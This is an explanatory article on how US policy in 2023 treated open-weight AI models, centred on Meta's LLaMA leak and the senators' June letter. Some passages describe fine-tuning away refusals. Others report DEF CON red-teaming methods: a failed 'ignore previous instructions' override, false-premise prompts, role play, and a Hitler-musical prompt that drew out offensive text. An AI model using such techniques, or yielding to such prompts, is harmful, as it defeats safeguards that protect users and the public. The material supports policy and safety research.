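# Open-weight models in White House frontier AI policy in 2023

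## Model weights, and what changes when they are published

In 2023 the United States government began to address the risks of the most capable artificial intelligence models, while Meta, the owner of Facebook, was releasing strong language models that people outside the company could download and run. Both developments were relevant to a letter from two senators in June, voluntary commitments that Meta and six other companies made at the White House in July, and an executive order in October. Much of the argument was about whether a developer should keep a model's weights private or publish them.

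### What weights are

A language model or an image generator turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The software converts the input into numbers and combines them, layer after layer, with a very large set of other numbers, called weights, to produce the output. During training, a computer automatically adjusts the weights over a vast number of examples, and at the end they hold what the model has learned. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, defined weights in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) as "numerical parameters within an AI model" that help determine its output.

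OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion of these parameters. In *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023), a statement for a House hearing, the start-up Stability AI compared that figure with the three and seven billion parameters of its own first language models. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The result is a set of files that can be copied at almost no cost.

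A base model has completed its main training but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests, so it continues whatever text a user gives it, including harmful text. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on far less data, that changes how an existing model behaves. Developers use it to turn a base model into an assistant that declines certain requests, and anyone with the weights can use it to undo that training. Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it produce harmful or faulty output, ideally while the developer can still act on the results.

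### What the developer gives up

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers use the model through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers, so every request goes through the developer's servers. The user of an open-weight model downloads the weights and runs the model on a personal computer or a rented machine, without the developer's involvement.

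A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the power to refuse requests. A company that runs a model as a service can close accounts, limit the number of requests, and filter inputs and outputs. A user with the weights can delete filters in the surrounding software and fine-tune away refusals that the developer trained into the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the altered copy can then circulate, so one person can remove the safeguards for many others. The framework is a joint work of the safety group Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that also publishes weights. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune on harmless data. People "jailbreak" closed models too, with cleverly worded prompts, and some developers sell fine-tuning through their APIs. NTIA nonetheless judged that open-weight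 models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

A developer that publishes a model's weights also cannot log private use of the model. The operator of a service can use logs to look for patterns of abuse and trace an incident to an account, though Tse and colleagues concede that even closed developers see only a narrow part of what customers do with the output. Nor can a developer that has published its weights make users label what they generate, because someone running the model at home can leave out the watermark or metadata that a service can add to its images.

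When the developer of a closed model finds a fault, it corrects the copy on its servers, and every user gets the fix at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only release a new version, which users may not adopt. Ordinary software has the same problem, but the user of an unpatched program is usually the one at risk and so has reason to update. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group that argues for openness, acknowledged that this incentive can be reversed with AI, because the "fault" may be a dangerous capability that a malicious user will want to keep (CDT, 2024).

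Of the controls a developer gives up by publishing weights, the ability to withdraw the model is the hardest to recover. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there is no way to roll back all existing copies of weights once they are available for public download. A hosting site can remove its copy, but users can keep sharing theirs. The French company Mistral AI released one model, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central point of control. The largest models need data-centre hardware, so a takedown request to a cloud company has more effect on them than on a model that fits on a laptop. Still, a developer can publish a closed model later but cannot reverse the decision, and a government rule introduced after publication can do little to restrict access to the weights.

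### What others gain

Publishing a model's weights most obviously benefits researchers. With a closed model, they can only send inputs and study the outputs. With the weights, they can examine the model's internal workings, repeat one another's experiments on a version that does not change, and test defences that require internal access. CDT cites a study of racial bias in response to African American English in which researchers could not run all their tests on GPT-4 because OpenAI kept it closed. In another case, researchers used an open-weight model to discover attacks and then tried them on GPT-4. That work helps defenders of closed models, but attackers can use the same method.

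Users gain privacy and independence. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own premises without sending records to another company, and a local model works without an internet connection. Businesses told CDT that frequent changes to closed models and their terms made it hard to keep products stable. A firm can also move an open-weight model between hosts, whereas fine-tuning bought from one provider does not transfer to another. Researchers have adapted open-weight models to languages that the large developers serve badly, including several Southeast Asian ones.

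Publishing weights can increase competition, because many organisations that cannot afford to train a leading model can afford to adapt one. But this gain is not automatic. CDT noted that Google's open mobile operating system and browser challenged Apple and Microsoft but also strengthened Google. A large company that publishes weights may be spreading power, building an industry around its own product, or both.

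In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed counting only marginal risk when weighing these gains against the losses. Marginal risk is the danger of misuse that an open-weight model adds beyond that from closed models and existing technology such as web search. If a search engine already finds the same instructions a model would give, publishing the model's weights adds little risk. They found that the evidence for marginal risk was weak for several kinds of misuse, and many companies and advocacy groups have since adopted their test. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the added risk over closed models as unclear.

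NTIA's chapter *AI Model Weights* describes a weakness in the test. Researchers mostly study models that are already out. Their results provide a baseline but cannot measure in advance what the next release will add, so proof of danger may come only after publication, when nobody can recall the files. NTIA also warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to publish one more. The case for publication is therefore strongest where a model is too weak to do serious harm, and it weakens as capability rises. The capability level at which publication is no longer justified depends on how much risk the person deciding will tolerate.

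### Open-weight and open-source

In software, "open source" normally describes a program whose licence lets anyone use and modify the code without restriction. Most models that people call "open source" fall short of this in one of two ways, and often in both. The developer may publish the weights but withhold the training data and training code, so that outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it. Or the licence may forbid certain uses, as the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) do. "Open-weight" means only that anyone may download the weights.

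The comparison with open-source software is also misleading because nobody can find a model's flaws by reading its billions of weights, as a programmer can spot an error by reading source code. Publishing the weights does let people run experiments on the model. In 2023 politicians and companies commonly called any openly released model "open source", regardless of its licence or what the developer had kept back.

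### Between secrecy and full publication

Developers have more options than publishing a model's weights or withholding them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts five years of releases into six levels of access. Irene Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts open-weight models, published the paper in February 2023, shortly before the question reached Washington.

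| Level | What outsiders receive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over time | GPT-2, which OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | A simple interface on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A channel for other software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 as first released |
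| Downloadable | The weights, without every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | GPT-J, BLOOM |

At most of these levels the developer also decides whether to admit everyone or vet applicants. Solaiman calls vetting "gating". It works tolerably well for a hosted model, because the developer can revoke access. She considered it an unreliable technical barrier for a downloadable model, because a researcher who has the file can send it to a colleague who does not have permission. She still thought it had some value, since it makes casual sharing harder. Meta tried a gated download with LLaMA that month.

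Solaiman observed that after OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, large companies increasingly kept their more powerful language models closed, while fully open models came mainly from groups founded on openness, such as EleutherAI and BigScience. She saw risks in both approaches, since closed development concentrates power in a few firms and open release makes controls hard to enforce.

### Stable Diffusion as a precedent

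Stability AI and its research partners released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and they planned to do so in stages. *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (ETCentric, 2022) reports that the company first gave the code to just over a thousand researchers. The company also offered a hosted version before publishing the weights. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn*, an AI Incident Database entry dated August 17, records a reported leak on the message board 4chan, where users made fake pornographic images of celebrities. The public release followed on August 22. The programmer Simon Willison (2022) saw one crucial difference from OpenAI's DALL-E: "they released the whole thing."

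Stability AI attached safeguards to the model. *Stable Diffusion Public Release* announced a classifier, on by default, to remove unwanted images, but said users could "readily" adjust its settings. The model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good home computer could supply, so users could make those adjustments in private. The licence, a RAIL, prohibited unlawful, exploitative or misleading use. Such a licence gives the developer grounds to sue people who break its terms, but the developer will seldom know who they are if it cannot see how people use the model.

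The gravest misuse was the production of child sexual abuse material. *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), a joint report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, found that offenders were using openly released image models to make it. Under one per cent of files sampled from communities dedicated to child sexual abuse were photorealistic AI images as of June 2023. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) reported that the share was still around one per cent in a later count, but that the proportion of the AI images that looked photorealistic had risen from about 66 to 82.8 per cent. Even a small share can do harm, because investigators who cannot tell a generated image from a photograph take longer to find actual victims.

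Stability AI then removed nude images from the training data for version 2, and users protested, as The Decoder reported in *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*. The new version did not affect existing copies of earlier ones. In 2024 Thorn still found version 1.5, which Runway ML had released in October 2022, to be the most popular base model among these offenders. That year it disappeared from Hugging Face, probably because Runway took it down, but it remained available on other platforms.

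Stable Diffusion is a limited precedent for language models. It was small, while the largest language models need hardware that few individuals own. Part of the problem also came from the training data rather than the release, since researchers found abuse images in that data in December 2023. But Thorn judged that hobbyists who fine-tuned the model on sexual content would have undone much of the benefit of careful preparation by the original developers.

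In May 2023, Stability AI told Congress that a model is a tool like a paintbrush or Photoshop, and that the user determines the result. In the same statement, the company promised to label AI-generated images in its hosted applications, but it could not promise this for copies of the model on other people's machines.

### The law at the start of 2023

US law at that time appears to have had no rule specifically on publishing model weights. Solaiman found no overarching standard for responsible release and no body able to set one, and she observed that the organisations building the systems largely decided how to release them. She also proposed that regulation could require documentation and audits for high-risk releases, which suggests that no such requirement existed.

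General law applied to what people did with a model. Sexual abuse images of children are illegal even when a computer generates them. A lender that uses a model must comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the Fair Housing Act covers a model that steers home buyers towards or away from certain neighbourhoods. These rules mainly apply to the person who makes the image or the firm that makes the decision. They don't settle what duties the publisher of the weights has. As late as November 2024, Thorn wrote that developers faced no legal liability for ignoring the kind of safety guidelines it recommended. Federal policy had no term of its own for these models until the executive order of October 2023 introduced "dual-use foundation model". Meta set its own terms of access when it released LLaMA in February 2023.

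## The release and leak of LLaMA, February to May 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, short for Large Language Model Meta AI, on February 24, 2023, and offered its weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, the files had leaked onto a public message board. By mid-March, hobbyists were running the smallest version on a phone, and a group at Stanford had turned it into an assistant for less than $600. In May, the White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to discuss safety but did not invite Meta.

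### The model

LLaMA is a family of four models with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, aimed to make models that needed little computing power to run. Earlier research had estimated how to train the best model with a fixed amount of computing power, recommending, for example, that a model with 10 billion parameters be trained on 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). That research did not account for the computing power needed to use the model afterwards, which is lower for a small model. The Meta team therefore trained small models for much longer than recommended, and found that the 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens. The two larger models were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the largest took about 21 days to train on 2,048 graphics processors.

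All the training data came from publicly available sources, which the team said made the work "compatible with open-sourcing". Two thirds of it was text from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and another 15 per cent came from a cleaned-up version of the same archive. Computer code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange supplied the rest. Some of the publicly available data was under copyright. The team said the Project Gutenberg books were in the public domain, but described its other book collection, Books3, only as part of a publicly available dataset.

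The team compared LLaMA with closed models from OpenAI (GPT-3), DeepMind (Chinchilla) and Google (PaLM), mostly using scores from those developers' own papers. The table gives some of the results as percentages, with a dash where the paper has no figure.

| Test | GPT-3, 175B | Chinchilla, 70B | PaLM, 540B | LLaMA, 13B | LLaMA, 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 78.9 | 80.8 | 83.4 | 79.2 | 84.2 |
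| RACE-high (reading) | 45.5 | – | 49.1 | 47.2 | 51.6 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 43.9 | 67.5 | 69.3 | 46.9 | 63.4 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | – | – | 56.5 | 17.8 | 50.9 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | – | – | 26.2 | 15.8 | 23.7 |

The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth of the parameters, and it ran on a single graphics processor. The largest LLaMA roughly matched Chinchilla and PaLM overall but trailed both on MMLU, perhaps because it was trained on fewer books and academic papers. These three comparison models were not the strongest of the day. GPT-3 dated from 2020, and ChatGPT was not in the comparison. One OpenAI model had already scored 77.4 on MMLU, which the Meta team acknowledged was far above its own best result.

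LLaMA was a base model, so it had not been trained to refuse requests. In a single side experiment, the team briefly fine-tuned the largest version on instructions and raised its MMLU score from 63.4 to 68.9. The result suggested that a little fine-tuning would improve the model substantially.

The paper's safety tests covered toxic language, bias and truthfulness. On about 100,000 prompts, the largest model produced slightly more toxic text when told to be polite and respectful than when not. Its average bias score was a little better than GPT-3's, though it did worse on religion. It answered 57 per cent of a set of trick questions truthfully, compared with 28 per cent for GPT-3. Touvron and colleagues cautioned that such tests were not enough to fully understand the model's risks. None of the tests measured how much the model would help someone write scams or malware, which matters more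 once strangers have the weights.

### Who could have it

In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta said it was "publicly releasing" the model, but it granted access case by case. Academic researchers, people affiliated with government or civil society organisations, and industrial research laboratories anywhere in the world could apply through a link in the paper. The licence allowed only noncommercial use and focused on research. Meta said it chose these terms "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

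The announcement did not give criteria for approval or explain how Meta would check an applicant's identity or plans. In June, two senators were still asking in a U.S. Senate letter (2023) how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them.

Meta said it shared the weights because few researchers could afford to train such a model, which held back work on bias, toxicity and false statements. But each approved applicant then had a complete copy, and only their agreement to the licence restricted what they did with it. Solaiman described this weakness of gated downloads the same month.

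### The leak

Accounts of the first upload differ by a day. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that a link to the model appeared on 4chan on a Friday, which would be March 3. *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (Tech Newsday, 2023) put it on Thursday evening and reported that a user called "llamanon" had posted the 7- and 65-billion-parameter versions in a discussion thread about chatbots. The post linked to a torrent, a file that lets people download from one another over BitTorrent. Several more torrents soon followed. Someone also filed a request for Meta to add a torrent link to its page on GitHub, the code-sharing site.

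The leaked files appeared genuine. The Verge spoke to several researchers who had downloaded them, including Matthew Di Ferrante, who compared the leaked version with the one Meta distributed and found that they matched. Meta did not deny the leak to The Verge but would not discuss its origin. It told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its release strategy as a balance of "responsibility and openness". Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that Meta would continue sharing the model with approved researchers.

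Meta also tried to get copies removed. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quoted a notice, which it attributed to GitHub, saying that Meta had requested a takedown of one user's copy as copyright infringement or unauthorised use. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, had posted the notice with a warning to users not to upload the weights. The copy went offline, but the torrents had no host that could take them down, and the people sharing them had not necessarily agreed to Meta's licence.

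According to Vice, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public. Stable Diffusion had leaked the year before, but the start-up behind it was about to publish it anyway. By March 8, Fortune was reporting on a revived argument over open and closed research (Guzman 2023, *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*). Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom The Verge cited that week, saw no documented cases of malicious use. They excluded student cheating and AI spam because the people responsible did not intend harm. This was weak reassurance about LLaMA itself, which had been in circulation for only a few days.

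Hardware seemed to be another limit. Computing quoted EleutherAI researcher Stella Biderman as saying that "most people don't own the hardware required to run" the largest version.

### What people built in March

Biderman's point held for the largest version, but programmers quickly found ways to run the smallest on ordinary devices. They used quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision. Going from 16 bits per weight to four reduces the smallest LLaMA's quality somewhat, but shrinks it from about 13 gigabytes to a little over three, small enough to fit in the memory of a cheap computer.

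Willison recorded the results day by day in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. On Saturday, March 11, a user reported running the four-bit version at ten seconds per token on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, with four gigabytes of memory. The user ran it with llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on everyday hardware. The next day another programmer released Dalai, which reduced installation to a couple of commands. On Monday someone ran the model on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token, and by Tuesday an older Pixel 5 took only one second per token. Willison had this kind of rapid tinkering in mind when he compared LLaMA's arrival to that of Stable Diffusion.

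The Stanford project released that Monday changed the model itself. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, wanted an assistant that academics could study, since the good ones were closed. They began with 175 instructions and answers that other researchers had written by hand. They showed samples of these to text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model, and had it write more until they had 52,000 instructions with answers, which cost less than $500 in API fees. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to produce those answers, which took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100 at typical cloud prices.

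Five of the student authors compared the two models' answers blind, preferring Alpaca's 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. The test was small and the judges had built Alpaca, though the blind format reduces the risk of bias. It used everyday tasks such as writing emails, and the group warned that its evaluation might be too narrow. Alpaca also made things up, apparently more often than the OpenAI model. In one example it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it had not been since 1974.

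Alpaca was cheap to make because Meta had already paid to train the small LLaMA model it was built on, and OpenAI's model had generated the examples used to fine-tune it. Meta's training took 82,432 processor-hours, about 3,400 times as many as Stanford's fine-tuning. Anyone with the leaked weights could also build on that training without paying for it. The Stanford group does not appear to have relied on the leak. It treated Meta's noncommercial licence as binding on Alpaca and asked the company for guidance before releasing any weights of its own.

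The group did put up a public demonstration, with a filter for harmful content, a hidden watermark in the output and terms of use. It soon took the demonstration down, saying it had mostly served its purpose and citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". By then it had published the data and method. Taori and colleagues accepted that people who trained their own version could avoid the filter and watermark, but argued that publishing the remaining pieces added little risk because the recipe was so simple. This was an early use of the marginal-risk argument, and it depended on their earlier decision to publish the recipe.

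### Meta and the White House meeting of May 4

On May 2, Axios' *Top AI CEOs will meet at White House* (2023) reported that the administration had invited the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Vice President Kamala Harris led the meeting two days later, and President Joe Biden dropped in. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was not invited. According to Mollman's *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn't invited* (2023), an official told CNN that the White House had wanted companies "currently leading in the space", especially in consumer products.

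By that standard, leaving Meta out made sense, because it had no popular chatbot and its chief technology officer had recently said only that it would commercialise generative AI by December. Nothing in the explanation suggests that the White House was punishing Meta for the leak. But because the list was based on consumer products, it omitted the company whose model was circulating most freely.

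The administration's message also fitted closed services best. The White House (2023), in its account of the meeting, said Biden had stressed companies' responsibility to make products safe "before they are deployed or made public". That could apply to published weights as well as to a chatbot, but officials did not say so explicitly. In the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), held the evening before, a senior official listed risks ranging from cyberattacks to biased hiring and lost jobs. Neither the official nor the reporters mentioned LLaMA or open-weight models.

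According to SC Magazine, one of the meeting's three topics was protecting AI systems from malicious actors. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023), released the same day, said that government cybersecurity experts would help leading AI companies protect their "AI models and networks". This help could protect a company's weights from theft, but it would be of little use to a company that planned to release them.

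### The DEF CON exercise

The fact sheet also announced that Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI would submit models for public red-teaming in August at DEF CON, a large hacking conference in Las Vegas. Two of these companies, Hugging Face and Stability AI, were prominent in releasing open-weight models. Meta and the Canadian developer Cohere were not on the original list but had joined by August.

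Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (2023), the organisers' press release, reports that 2,244 people took part over two and a half days, including 220 community college students. Each had 50 minutes at a laptop to attempt as many of 21 challenges as possible. The organisers had based the challenges on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Participants might try to make a model get a sum wrong, invent a mountain range or call one group of people less valuable than another. They submitted their successes to judges for points. They exchanged 164,208 messages with the models, slightly fewer than the figure in the headline.

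Participants did not know whose model they were attacking. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reported that the models' defences varied widely and that at least one had few or none. One doctoral student got a model to write a love song to the Holocaust by asking for a song from a musical about Hitler. Judges sometimes disagreed about what counted as a failure, as when a model said doctors were more valuable than people in other professions.

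The organisers published their analysis in 2024. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives the share of submitted attempts that judges accepted:

| Challenge | Accepted, per cent |
|---|---|
| Faulty mathematics | 76 |
| Invented geography | 61 |
| Legal misinformation | 45 |
| Treating demographic groups unequally through overcorrection | 40 |
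| Calling a group of people less valuable | 24 |
| Excusing human rights violations | 20 |

Participants chose which conversations to submit, so these figures do not show how often the models fail in ordinary use. They do show that it was much easier to get a model to state a falsehood than to endorse something abhorrent. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question with a false premise worked much better. When asked about Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer, one chatbot accepted the premise and described the country's large ore reserves. Reports differ on how well role play worked. ITPro Today reported that the models mostly resisted stock characters such as the evil twin, while the organisers' summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*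 (2024) listed role play among the most successful methods.

The exercise revealed little about open-weight models. The published data did not identify the developers, so nobody could use it to compare open-weight models with closed ones. The comparison would have been uneven even with that information, since some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied a model with extra filters. The organisers described the event as a test of "closed-source API models", and every participant worked through an API, so nobody could fine-tune a model or remove its safeguards.

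The plan for dealing with flaws also suited hosted models best. On the May press call, the official said organisers would disclose problems to the companies so the companies could fix them.

A follow-up at DEF CON in August 2024 tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 hackers took part and earned cash for showing that the model's documentation needed to disclose something about its purpose, abilities or hazards. A panel that included OLMo's own safety staff decided which changes to make. Corrected documentation can at least warn people who already have the weights.

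## The senators' letter to Meta and the debate in Washington, June 2023

On June 6, 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak of LLaMA. They accused Meta of releasing the model without a meaningful risk assessment and asked nine questions about the decision. They wrote as the leaders of a Senate subcommittee, and the letter was not a White House initiative.

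### The senators and their authority

Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), a press release from Hawley's office, linked the letter to a subcommittee hearing in May. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, testified at that hearing. Altman agreed with calls for a new agency to regulate AI.

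The senators asked Meta to respond by June 15, but Meta had no legal duty to do so. Congress would normally need a subpoena to compel an answer. The senators did not threaten a penalty or propose a ban on publishing weights, but they reminded Zuckerberg that Congress was considering legislation and that Meta was under a consent decree, a binding settlement, with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). If Meta ignored the letter, it risked annoying two senators who would help write any new law.

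### The argument of the letter

The senators began their letter with the benefits of openness. They accepted that outsiders with access to a full model can find its weaknesses, develop fixes, and do research that is harder with closed systems such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. They also warned that concentrating AI expertise in a few companies could stifle competition and entrench the largest firms.

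The senators then described how people had used Stable Diffusion to make violent and sexual images, including pornographic fakes of real people. People had also misused ChatGPT, a closed product, for malware, phishing, financial fraud and obscene content involving children. Although people had abused both kinds of model, the senators considered open ones more dangerous because a company can update a closed model when it discovers abuse, while a released model stays available to criminals in its original form. They limited this claim to the current stage of the technology.

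This is the soundest part of the letter because it follows from the developer's loss of control over copies and does not require proof that LLaMA had already hurt anyone. But it shows only that a mistake with an open-weight model lasts longer. Whether Meta should have withheld LLaMA also depends on the model's marginal risk.

The senators finished by arguing that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely, yet it "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" before the release. They put "leak" in quotation marks and pointed out that the company's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had described open models as key to its commercial success. They also contrasted Meta's brief safety documentation with the longer material OpenAI had published about ChatGPT and GPT-4.

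LeCun's public position shows that Meta had a commercial interest in openness. In a New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald, he predicted that "the platform that will win will be the open one". But a company can favour open models without wanting a particular leak, and Meta had asked GitHub to remove at least one copy. The senators had better grounds for calling the leak foreseeable, because Solaiman had described this weakness of gated downloads in February.

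### The nine questions

Several of the questions had multiple parts, and some subjects came up more than once. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | What the senators asked | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Did Meta assess the likelihood and effects of LLaMA reaching people it had not approved? Whom did it consult? How does it judge releases in general, and would it publish that documentation? | 1, 7 |
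| Vetting and security | How many researchers did Meta approve, and by what criteria? What safeguards against a leak did it use or consider? | 1 |
| Tracking misuse | What had Meta done to limit the damage and follow how people used the model, including for fraud and spam on its own platforms? | 2 |
| Safeguards in the model | What did Meta do during and after training to prevent use in fraud, self-harm and cybercrime? | 3 |
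| Lessons from the leak | Had Meta changed its policies on sharing models? | 4 |
| Alternatives | Had Meta considered offering an API or a restricted environment? When does it consider full access necessary? | 5 |
| Limits on release | Did Meta have a policy for withholding models above a certain capability or size? | 6 |
| Data | Did Meta train LLaMA on its customers' data? When does it use personal data for AI research? | 8, 9 |

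With an API, Meta could have kept the controls of a closed developer, and researchers could still have measured bias and false statements in the output, two of the problems Meta said it wanted them to study. The senators therefore asked Meta in their fifth question to explain which research needed the weights. Meta had not explained this in its announcement.

In their sixth question, the senators asked at what point Meta would stop publishing its models, and suggested a limit based on either what a model can do or its number of parameters. Parameters are easy to count but are a poor measure of risk. A limit set at the size of GPT-3 would have allowed Meta to publish every version of LLaMA, even though the second-smallest beat the far larger GPT-3 on most tests. A limit based on capability fits the danger better, but someone has to choose the tests and run them before the release.

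Meta had already answered part of the eighth question. It listed seven sources of training data, none of them a Meta service, in the model card, a short document describing a model and its intended uses. The list does not show whether the web archives on it contained any public Facebook or Instagram posts.

### Testing the evidence

The senators' comparison of LLaMA with ChatGPT was uneven because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests, while LLaMA was a base model. The senators wrote that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone's son who needs money to get out of trouble, while LLaMA wrote it. They added that LLaMA would also give answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. In its model card, as copied in Hugging Face's *LLaMA Model Card*, Meta said that it had not trained LLaMA with human feedback and that the model could therefore produce toxic or offensive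 content. Meta also said that nobody should build applications on the model without further work on the risks.

The comparison therefore shows the effect of an extra stage of training, not that an open-weight model is bound to behave worse than a closed one. The senators were still right about what people could do with the files Meta had released, and a warning in a model card does not stop anyone from using the model to write a fraudulent note. Refusal training would have given only limited protection, since users could have undone it.

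The senators did not cite a source for LLaMA's answers or say which version produced them. Some of their examples resemble the output of Stanford's Alpaca. According to the New York Times article, a Stanford researcher got that system to explain how to dispose of a body without being caught and to write comments supporting Hitler's views. In a private chat, he compared distributing the technology to making a grenade available to everyone in a grocery store.

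The senators wrote that Stanford had taken Alpaca down over incorrect information and troubling responses. The article they cited, Gizmodo's *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to ‘Hallucinations’ and Rising Costs*, also gave cost as a reason, as did Taori and colleagues. Leaving out cost makes the withdrawal look more like an emergency than the group's own notice suggested. But the project's leader, Tatsunori Hashimoto, told the New York Times that the group had become "increasingly concerned about misuse potential beyond a research setting", which supports the senators' main point about Alpaca.

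The senators also exaggerated how people were using LLaMA on the dating app Tinder, writing that they had used it to generate profiles and "automate conversations". Their source, Vice's *People Trying to Use Facebook’s Leaked AI to Improve Their Tinder Matches*, described a chatbot that the software engineer Alfredo Ortega had built from the leaked model. Users had to copy its suggestions into Tinder by hand, and Ortega said only that automation was "just a matter of time". In Vice's own tests, GPT-4 also wrote Tinder profiles, and they were better. The example shows that people were experimenting with the leaked weights, but it is weak evidence of added danger, because a closed model could do the same job.

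The senators misapplied the figure of 96 per cent. They wrote that pornographic deepfakes of real people "disproportionately feature women 96% of the time", but the title of the Fast Company article they cited gives 96 per cent as the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic. The number came from Deeptrace, an Amsterdam cybersecurity company that had found 14,678 deepfake videos online. According to Vice, Deeptrace then checked the gender of the people shown in 7,144 videos from five pornographic sites and fewer than 500 from YouTube. All the pornographic videos it analysed targeted women, so the senators understated how heavily this abuse falls on women.

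The figure's age matters more to their argument. Croft (2019) reported Deeptrace's research in Fortune in October 2019, almost three years before the release of Stable Diffusion. By then the number of deepfake videos had nearly doubled in nine months, according to DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise*. The figure predates the wide availability of open-weight image generators, so it cannot show how much they added to the problem. The senators' underlying claim about Stable Diffusion was still correct, as the celebrity fakes on 4chan had shown.

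The senators wrote that LLaMA differed from earlier public models in "size and sophistication". They were wrong about size, because BLOOM, a fully open model from 2022, was larger, with more than 170 billion parameters. They had a better case on sophistication. GPT-NeoX, an openly released model with 20 billion parameters, scored 33.6 per cent on the multiple-choice test MMLU, where guessing scores about 25 per cent. The largest LLaMA model scored 63.4 per cent.

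The senators found it stunning that Meta appeared not to have considered the ethics of a public release in its paper or model card. The card does have a section on ethical considerations, where Meta mentioned misinformation and offensive content, said the model should not inform decisions central to human life and described how it had filtered the training data. But that section covers what the model might produce, not what would happen if the weights spread beyond approved researchers. The senators were therefore right that Meta's published documents did not address the risks of a public release. They could not know whether Meta had assessed those risks internally, which is presumably why they asked about that first.

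The senators' comparison of Meta's documentation with OpenAI's was also selective. OpenAI had published more about the misuse of its models, but Meta had disclosed LLaMA's training sources, the size of each version and the computing power it used, which outside researchers would also want to know. The New York Times described Google and OpenAI as increasingly secretive about their methods.

### The critics

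VentureBeat interviewed several people who saw the letter as a threat to open development, and some suspected that competitors were behind it. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, said it "almost feels like OpenAI and Congress are working together now". Steven Weber, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, compared Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, with the Microsoft of the 1990s, which attacked the free operating system Linux.

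OpenAI and Google had a commercial reason to want fewer free alternatives. Google engineers were discussing the threat, and one warned in a leaked memo that both companies could lose their lead to open models. But neither Falcon nor Weber offered evidence that a competitor had influenced the senators. The letter also warned against the dominance of a few companies, which would be odd in a letter written for OpenAI's benefit.

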